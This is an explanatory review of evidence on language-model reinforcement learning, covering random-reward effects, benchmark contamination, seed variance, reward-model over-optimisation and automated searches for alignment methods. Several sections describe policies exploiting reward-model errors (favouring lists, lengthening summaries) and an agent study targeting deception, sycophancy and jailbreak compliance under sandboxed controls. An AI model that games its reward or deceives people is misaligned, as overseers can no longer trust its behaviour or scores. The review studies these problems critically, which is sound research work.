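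The effect largely vanished in other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, benefited from informative rewards, such as those based on correct answers or majority votes, but uninformative rewards left it unchanged or made it worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the effect disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions are newer than the model. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better there, while the other four rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

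### Old habits and clipped updates

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to training amplifying habits the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

Starting each answer with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points, so reinforcing the use of Python helps only a model that is good at it. But code can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping while the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500.

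Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can reinforce a habit because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each batch of answers can change the model. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further rewards for it but not penalties. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further penalties but not rewards. With random rewards, these effects pull probabilities back towards their old values, but not equally for all tokens. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward pull never acts on it. On average, clipping therefore raises the probability of tokens that were already likely.

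When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards produced no improvement on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to one-eighth. The third kept the number of updates the same, but its results were erratic, with large gains in some runs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper bound on the clipping effect and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families. QwQ comes from the same team as Qwen, so Llama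 is better evidence that the effect extends beyond one developer's models.

### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose contamination as a rival explanation, meaning that test questions were in the model's original training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. It completed none of the questions from a version of LiveMathBench released after the model was.

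This explanation is compatible with clipping. A memorised answer consists of tokens the model already considers very likely, which are the tokens clipping favours.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to test the effect of rewards without contamination. The problems had 5 or 10 steps, with 700 of each kind used for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems.

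However, contamination isn't the only difference in this comparison. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long calculations involving awkward decimals. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was still 1 or 0. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general, but we can't tell from it how much of the MATH-500 gain came from memory.

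### Random rewards on new problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They compared two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one saved at the end of general training and the other slightly later, after training on selected high-quality data had begun. Each version wrote a set of answers, to which the researchers assigned random rewards. They then trained both versions on each set, so that both learned from the same answers and rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

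| Answers written by | Stage trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier stage | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later stage | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later stage | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later stage gained more from identical data, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot fully explain the gains. The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an even later stage, which began at 20.5% accuracy. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% without that instruction.

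These results rule out contamination as a complete explanation, but the best runs are easy to misread. An accuracy of 80% is far too high to be a measurement error for a model that started at 13.5%, but the average gain in that row was only 4.5 points, and nobody could have identified the best run without checking answers. Running 16 random trainings and keeping the most accurate one is a random search with correct answers as its outer metric, so the information about which answers are right comes from the selection rather than the reward.

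### Swings from seeds and settings

Reasoning scores also vary for reasons unrelated to training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample their answers. It then varied the temperature (how randomly a model picks its next token), top-p (how many of the less likely tokens the model may pick from), the hardware and the testing software.

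| What changed | Largest reported swing in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature | 15 |
| Top-p | 8 |
| Hardware | 8 |
| Testing software | 4.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least ten seeds on such small tests.

Several published gains disappeared in the new tests. The three OpenRS models had published gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but they now averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, while the model they started from averaged 28.7%. DeepScaleR kept a clear lead at 37.0%. Three reinforcement learning methods also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, but changed its AIME 2025 score by at most two points.

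MATH-500 is larger and its scores are steadier, usually with a standard deviation below two points, so sampling luck can't explain a gain of 21.4 points. But those standard deviations come from retesting a finished model, and training it again with a new seed adds more variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs that differed only in their seed averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on that study's own tests. That 7.7-point range is as large as the difference between correct and random rewards in Shao's experiment. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards helped consistently over several seeds, but their main comparison shows only one learning curve per reward. The order of the five rewards is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them helped.

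The 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured before training is also much higher than Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4%, because the prompt and other test settings differed. Shao and colleagues got 68.8% from the untrained model by putting a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question. Random rewards raised the model's score to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above their starting score, 6.5 above Hochlehnert and colleagues' and only 2.0 above the score with the Latin. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 78.5%, 9.7 points above the score with the Latin. These comparisons are rough, since a better prompt might have raised the trained models' scores too, but training with random rewards seems to have achieved little that a change of prompt could not.

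Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. The papers reported starting scores well below official or standardised figures, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly.

### The placebo as a control

A placebo reward is a control for claims about rewards, as random sampling is for claims about architectures. Random sampling removes only the selection, while a placebo reward removes only the information in the reward and keeps the starting model, questions, update rule and number of updates the same. It therefore measures how much the model improves when the reward carries no information about the task. Only the improvement beyond the control can count as evidence for the method. In Shao's experiment, that is 7.7 of the 29.1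 points gained by rewarding correct answers.

Unlike random sampling, random rewards can damage a model, which limits what the subtraction can show. Suppose a placebo lowers accuracy by five points and a new reward leaves it unchanged. The new reward is five points better than the placebo but no better than the untrained model. A new reward should therefore beat both the placebo and the untrained model, with the best available prompt for each. Results from random rewards can vary widely between runs, so the placebo also needs several training seeds.

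This control matters most when training begins with a capable model. Eureka's robots start with no skills, so a random reward would presumably teach them almost nothing. A language model may already be able to solve many problems it gets wrong with a particular prompt, and almost any training might bring out some of that ability.

### Majority votes and confidence

Some researchers propose rewards that a model generates itself, without an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides these into rewards for agreement between several answers and rewards for confidence. TTRL, an early example of the first kind, treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct.

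Training on majority votes raised the model's score by 27.1 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points gained with the answer key. Compared with training on random rewards, majority votes added 5.7 points and the answer key 7.7. The 5.7 points could be partly luck, because each reward was tested in only one training run. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct provides better evidence that majority votes carry information, because it improved with them but not with random rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models. It worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve models from other families.

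Confidence rewards have weaker support. One version, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, and averages this over the answer:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(uniform distribution ‖ model's distribution)

KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With only two possible tokens, a 60:40 split would score 0.02 when compared with an even split, and a 90:10 split would score 0.51. A model can raise this score by becoming more confident in any answer, including a wrong one.

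In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small general-purpose Qwen model collapsed completely when trained on science questions with self-certainty as the reward. With majority vote as the reward, the reward rose sharply and then performance fell. Only a mathematics model trained on mathematics problems remained stable with majority votes, and it too collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Three of the papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised for low starting scores had proposed confidence rewards. Before anyone can credit the gains in those papers to confidence, they need to be compared with both a placebo and a properly tested starting model.

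### Placebo rewards in 2026

Tests on newer models have not settled the debate. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B like those in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but none in Llama or OLMo. It also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from better use of existing skills, such as laying out a solution properly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers the cause an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, but it concludes that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark that is older than the model.

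Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and comparing them with format rewards and random rewards. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they add that the large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Researchers have since studied random rewards, but there is little sign that they are a standard control. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes another reward that needs no answer key. Its baselines are rewards based on correct answers, majority votes and confidence. These comparisons can show which reward works best, but if all the rewards benefit from the same hidden ability, the comparisons cannot show how much any reward adds. A random-reward control would require one more set of training runs, each of which took about a day on eight graphics processors in Shao's experiments.

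## Reward models that differ only in their random seed

When no program can check an answer, as with a summary or advice, developers usually learn the reward from human judgements. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a placebo reward, a reward model should carry information about what people want. But two training runs on the same comparisons can produce reward models that look equally accurate yet reward different behaviour.

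### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers response 2 to response 1 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(2 preferred to 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

If two responses have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

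Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so the comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect how one model ranks responses to the same prompt, but it matters when researchers combine the scores of several models.

### Twenty-five models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the seed matters. They pretrained a language model, T5, five times at each of three sizes. Only the seed differed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the same human comparisons, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that agree with the source. (The last task used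 labels for single examples instead of comparisons.)

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The models differed much more when they had to pick the best of many responses. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same Reddit summary.

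| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed (%) | Different pretraining seeds (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 78 | 50 |
| 16 | 57 | 40 | 6 |
| 64 | 43 | 26 | 2 |

The rewards suggest that it matters when reward models choose different summaries. The disagreement would be harmless if the top summaries were about equally good, as with architectures whose ranking changes with the seed. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with other pretraining seeds gave the same choices an average of 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. This is best-of-N inflation, with the reward model's errors as the noise. Models with the same pretraining seed gave 2.63, which reveals less than half of the inflation. Much of the error evidently comes from pretraining,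 before the model is trained on any human comparisons.

### Gains that reverse

With normally distributed noise, best-of-N selection exaggerates the gain, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Reward models can fail more seriously. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

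The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This reversal is called over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

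They also suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. But they averaged most of those results over several seeds, which would hide the differences that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### What averaging fixed

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty in training to fix the undetermined constant in each model's scores, then combined five models at a time. The five differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds.

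In tests with the largest models, a single reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model rated that pick above the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%.

Averaging helped more in reinforcement learning, where a penalty λ keeps the policy close to its starting point. A smaller λ allows heavier optimisation. The table gives the larger reward model's scores for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models.

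| λ | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, the gain reverses once λ falls below 0.1. Averaging reward models pretrained with different seeds delays the reversal and makes it much smaller. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, so it may make the same errors. Averaging also did better when the judge was a separate language model without that training, but this evaluation showed more reversals.

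Averaging could not remove errors that all five models shared. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the human comparisons, but roughly 50% of responses after reinforcement learning with the averaged reward. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual agreement became shorter and left out numbers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a study from the same year that used a gold reward model, had reached a more optimistic conclusion about averaging.

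*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this failure mathematically. Averaging more reward models brings the policy closer to the one that is best for their mean reward, even if that mean is biased. Some of the bias may come from the base model, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even when they were trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source.

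### Why this is worse than seed variance in NAS

If a second NAS run returns a different architecture, researchers can train both and count the test images each one misclassifies. Everyone accepts that count as the score, so enough runs will show which architecture is better and how reliable the search is.

Rerunning reward learning with a new seed changes the scoring function itself. Suppose one reward model ranks an answer first and another ranks it tenth, and both are 71% accurate on held-out comparisons. Their accuracy doesn't show which ranking is right, because the held-out pairs resemble the training data, while optimisation moves the policy towards responses that don't. Retesting with new seeds, the usual remedy for a lucky result, removes only the errors that vary with the seed. To find the rest, people have to judge what the trained policy writes. Eisenstein and colleagues used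 automatic judges for this, so their estimates of how much averaging reward models helps also depend on the models used as judges.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

More data would not always identify a single reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible with unlimited data of various kinds. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

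new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long episode the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting point, so the best behaviour stays the same. Observing perfect behaviour therefore can't reveal which version the person had in mind.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. If raters' mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, becoming more frequent as two options get closer in value, then the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is, whereas perfect comparisons show only the order. Unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind, between behaviour fragments of any length, would determine the reward for every possible move. In practice, data are finite and raters may not follow the model.

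The remaining ambiguity is often harmless if the agent stays in the environment where the reward was learned, but it can matter greatly elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's worst option.

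### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training an agent with each reward would not reveal this error as long as A was available. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed the EPIC distance, which compares rewards without training a policy. It first removes potential shaping by adjusting the reward R for each move:

adjusted reward = R(s, s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × M

Here m(s) is the average reward for moves out of s, and M is the average over all moves. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

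In a world with two states, A and B, the agent can stay or switch at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A steady reward gives 1 for every step that ends in B. A lump-sum reward gives 10 for entering B and −10 for leaving. An entry reward gives 1 for entering B and 0 for leaving.

| Move | Steady | Lump-sum | Entry | Steady, adjusted | Lump-sum, adjusted | Entry, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
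| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

The distance between the steady and lump-sum rewards is 0, even though they look very different. An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the steady reward, the same as the lump sum. The entry reward differs from the steady one in only one number, yet their correlation is about 0.1 and their distance is 0.67. An agent trained with the entry reward would keep moving between A and B to collect it repeatedly.

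Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even in a changed environment. But the limit is loose. In the two-state world, it allows the shuttling agent to lose more than 300 points of steady reward, but the agent actually loses 4.7.

In the maze experiment, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well agents trained on it performed. Two rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced good agents, even after the researchers moved a wall, while two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor ones. But the distance depends on which moves the comparison covers. The researchers also built a "mirage" reward that was wrong only near one remote spot, and agents trained with it failed. Its distance was 0.02 when the researchers sampled moves from a randomly acting agent, which seldom reached that spot, and 0.40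 when they mixed in moves from an expert.

EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison, and nobody has one for helpfulness. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distance from one another and giving more credence to larger groups. This works only if the rewards have independent errors. The errors of the reward models that all favoured lists were not independent.

### Whether benchmark scores predict results after training

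Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its tests, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

Across 113 reward models, the benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling performance on other tasks. Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy called Tulu with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows six of the 17.

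| Reward model's base and training | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, normal labels | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, normal labels | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, normal labels | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, normal labels | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Very bad reward models gave bad results. The model that scored close to guessing left the policy almost unchanged. It serves as a rough placebo, and suggests that the gains of about six points came from information in the better rewards. However, differences in benchmark score between about 50 and 69 made no visible difference to the results. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models barely improved the policy, apparently because it started from a model fine-tuned differently from Tulu, though both share the same Llama base.

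Malik and colleagues reported each policy's results at its best point in training and with the best of several settings. This selection could hide over-optimisation, so the similar results do not show that the reward models were equally safe to optimise for longer.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. On pairs from RewardBench 2, one was 87.9% accurate and the other 88.5%, and they were equally close on two other benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same policy in a separate run. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with the first model and collapsed with the second. When it chose correctly on RewardBench 2, the second model gave unsound reasons 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the first. Unsound reasoning is a plausible explanation for the collapse,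 but the evidence comes from only two models, and another language model both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

Accuracy treats every error alike, although many errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that a wrong reward for a response the policy almost never writes makes little difference. Rewarding a mediocre response too little can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that response. Accuracy measures that account for these effects usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which has reward models judge responses by individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with downstream results than other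 benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-N sampling and PPO.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself, because the result depends on the policy. The retrained model will have a new seed, though, and its benchmark score will not show which of its errors the policy will learn to exploit.

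## Automated discovery of alignment methods

Developers can train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, using a loss computed directly from the comparisons. In 2024, researchers had GPT-4 search for a better loss of this kind. By 2026, agents at the AI company Anthropic were searching over whole training methods for reducing failures such as deception. Both searches ranked candidates by benchmark scores, which can rise without the model behaving better.

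### From DPO to DiscoPOP

The standard loss is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each comparison, it measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, the reference model:

ρ = log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and p_ref is the probability under the reference model. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, ρ is log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. The DPO loss is

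log(1 + e^(−βρ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with βρ as the difference in reward. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write alternatives as code. GPT-4 started from four established losses and their scores, and received a new score after each proposal. The loss that the researchers named DiscoPOP blends DPO with an exponential loss:

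(1 − w) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + w × e^(−βρ), with w = σ(βρ/0.05)

The search kept β at 0.05, which gives these values:

| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

The DPO loss falls steadily as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. DiscoPOP's loss rises as that shift goes from −2.4 to 1.4, so doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's at the start of training makes the loss worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that pairs with unreliable labels may get trapped in this region. On a film-review task, 1.35% of the training pairs fell there, and their two answers differed in quality by an average of 0.98, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. But the published averages for the regions on either side match the overall 3.86 only if they are swapped. With that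 correction, the answers in pairs below the region are nearly as close in quality, differing by 1.14, so the region doesn't single out doubtful labels very well.

### A lead smaller than the gap between two DPO models

Lu and colleagues tried about 100 losses. They used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter model, which took half an hour on eight GPUs. The outer metric was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10. The best loss scored 7.978 and DPO scored 7.888. DiscoPOP scored 7.916, which ranked sixth among the seven discovered losses they listed. Its lead over DPO amounts to a total of four or five points across 160 graded answers.

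The study also includes a second DPO model, the official release that supplied the training recipe. It scored 7.810, so two models trained with the same loss differ by almost three times DiscoPOP's lead. Two models give only a very rough estimate of the noise, a standard deviation of about 0.055. With that much noise, the best of 100 equally good losses would score about 0.14 above average, more than the top loss's 0.09 lead over DPO.

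The researchers then tested the seven losses on three other tasks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges whether an answer is better than a rival's. The table gives win rates with standard errors.

| Test (win rate, %) | DPO, retrained | DPO, official release | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 13.21 ± 1.02 |
| Same, corrected for length | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
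| AlpacaEval, against the starting model, corrected for length | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
| Reddit summaries, against human-preferred ones | 88.27 ± 1.07 | – | 87.63 ± 1.10 |

The paper's highlighted gain, from 11.23% to 13.21%, is about 1.4 standard errors. After correction for length, DiscoPOP leads the retrained DPO model by two percentage points and the official one by 0.05. Its clearest win is in the comparison against the starting model, but in that comparison the two DPO models differ by 3.5 points, nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead over the better one. The standard errors reflect only the sampling of test questions, not differences between training runs.

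Four of the seven discovered losses, including the one that scored highest on MT-Bench, did worse than the retrained DPO model in comparisons with GPT-4. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP for its performance and unusual shape after seeing these results, so the held-out tests became part of the selection.

### No retuned DPO and no random variants

Every loss used the settings of the official DPO recipe, which people had chosen to suit DPO. However, the search had about 100 attempts, and nobody gave DPO as many with other seeds, learning rates and values of β. One of the discovered losses suggests that small adjustments to DPO might have been enough. It is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9, or by 0.45 when the model has moved towards the rejected answer. It scored higher than DiscoPOP on MT-Bench, in the uncorrected AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-4 and on the summaries.

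The study also had no baseline of random variants. The closest control was on a small image-classification task, where GPT-4 found fewer improvements when it did not receive scores. This suggests that feedback can help such a search, but the researchers did not repeat the test on preference losses.

The researchers varied β for both losses only on the film-review task. DiscoPOP earned somewhat higher rewards at low values of β, but training failed when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. GPT-4's code also used β inconsistently, and the researchers corrected it by hand.

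No independent team appears to have repeated the search or compared DiscoPOP with a retuned DPO. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DiscoPOP's search optimised the loss directly on the final task. The paper instead finds a loss on simulated robots and then transfers it to language models, which is a harder test of generality. Retraining DPO and DiscoPOP on five new seeds each would have taken a tenth of the original search's compute. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that DiscoPOP is about as good as DPO, but not that it is better.

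### Agents that try 150 training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents search over nearly everything in a training method, including the loss, the data and direct edits to the model's internal activations. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise harmful requests). The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

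For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, wrote a short paper describing its next method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. Each search produced scores for roughly 150 methods, which took about 75 hours of training in total.

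The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The outer metric is the geometric mean, over the benchmarks, of the share of the gap to 1.0 that a method closes. Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% on three benchmarks gets about 17%, while an ordinary average would give 34%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved gets zero. This makes it harder to score well by fitting a single benchmark.

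The study has several controls that most reward searches lack. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw their questions. The operating system blocked their access to another held-out benchmark, and they were not told which one it was. They could not use answers from a stronger model as training data. They also had to describe each method before seeing its result, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards.

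For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tested it further. The improvement persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, an audit in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the target, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Petri played no part in the selection, so it is a proper final test, similar in design to staged re-evaluation. The result claim, that these methods reduce the failures as measured, is much better supported than DiscoPOP's.

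### The cost in other abilities

A method was disqualified only if a model became significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, said that the methods preserved capability. The later paper says they "largely" did, and its title no longer includes "reliably".

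### Four or five human ideas against 150 methods

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas, trained a model with each on three seeds, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

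The humans never saw a result and could not revise anything. They had four or five attempts per failure, while the agents had about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of 150 inflates the agents' score and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

By a rough calculation, luck could account for a substantial part of the result on sycophancy, where the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap, but it could not explain the difference on deception. A benchmark of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points when accuracy is near 50%, which is 7% of the remaining gap. Averaging over four benchmarks halves that error, and the best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about 9 percentage points more of the gap than it really does.

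The deception methods also show that the extra attempts led mainly to refinements. The best human idea and the agents' winner share the same core idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. They differ mainly in details, such as the use of paired examples that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement.

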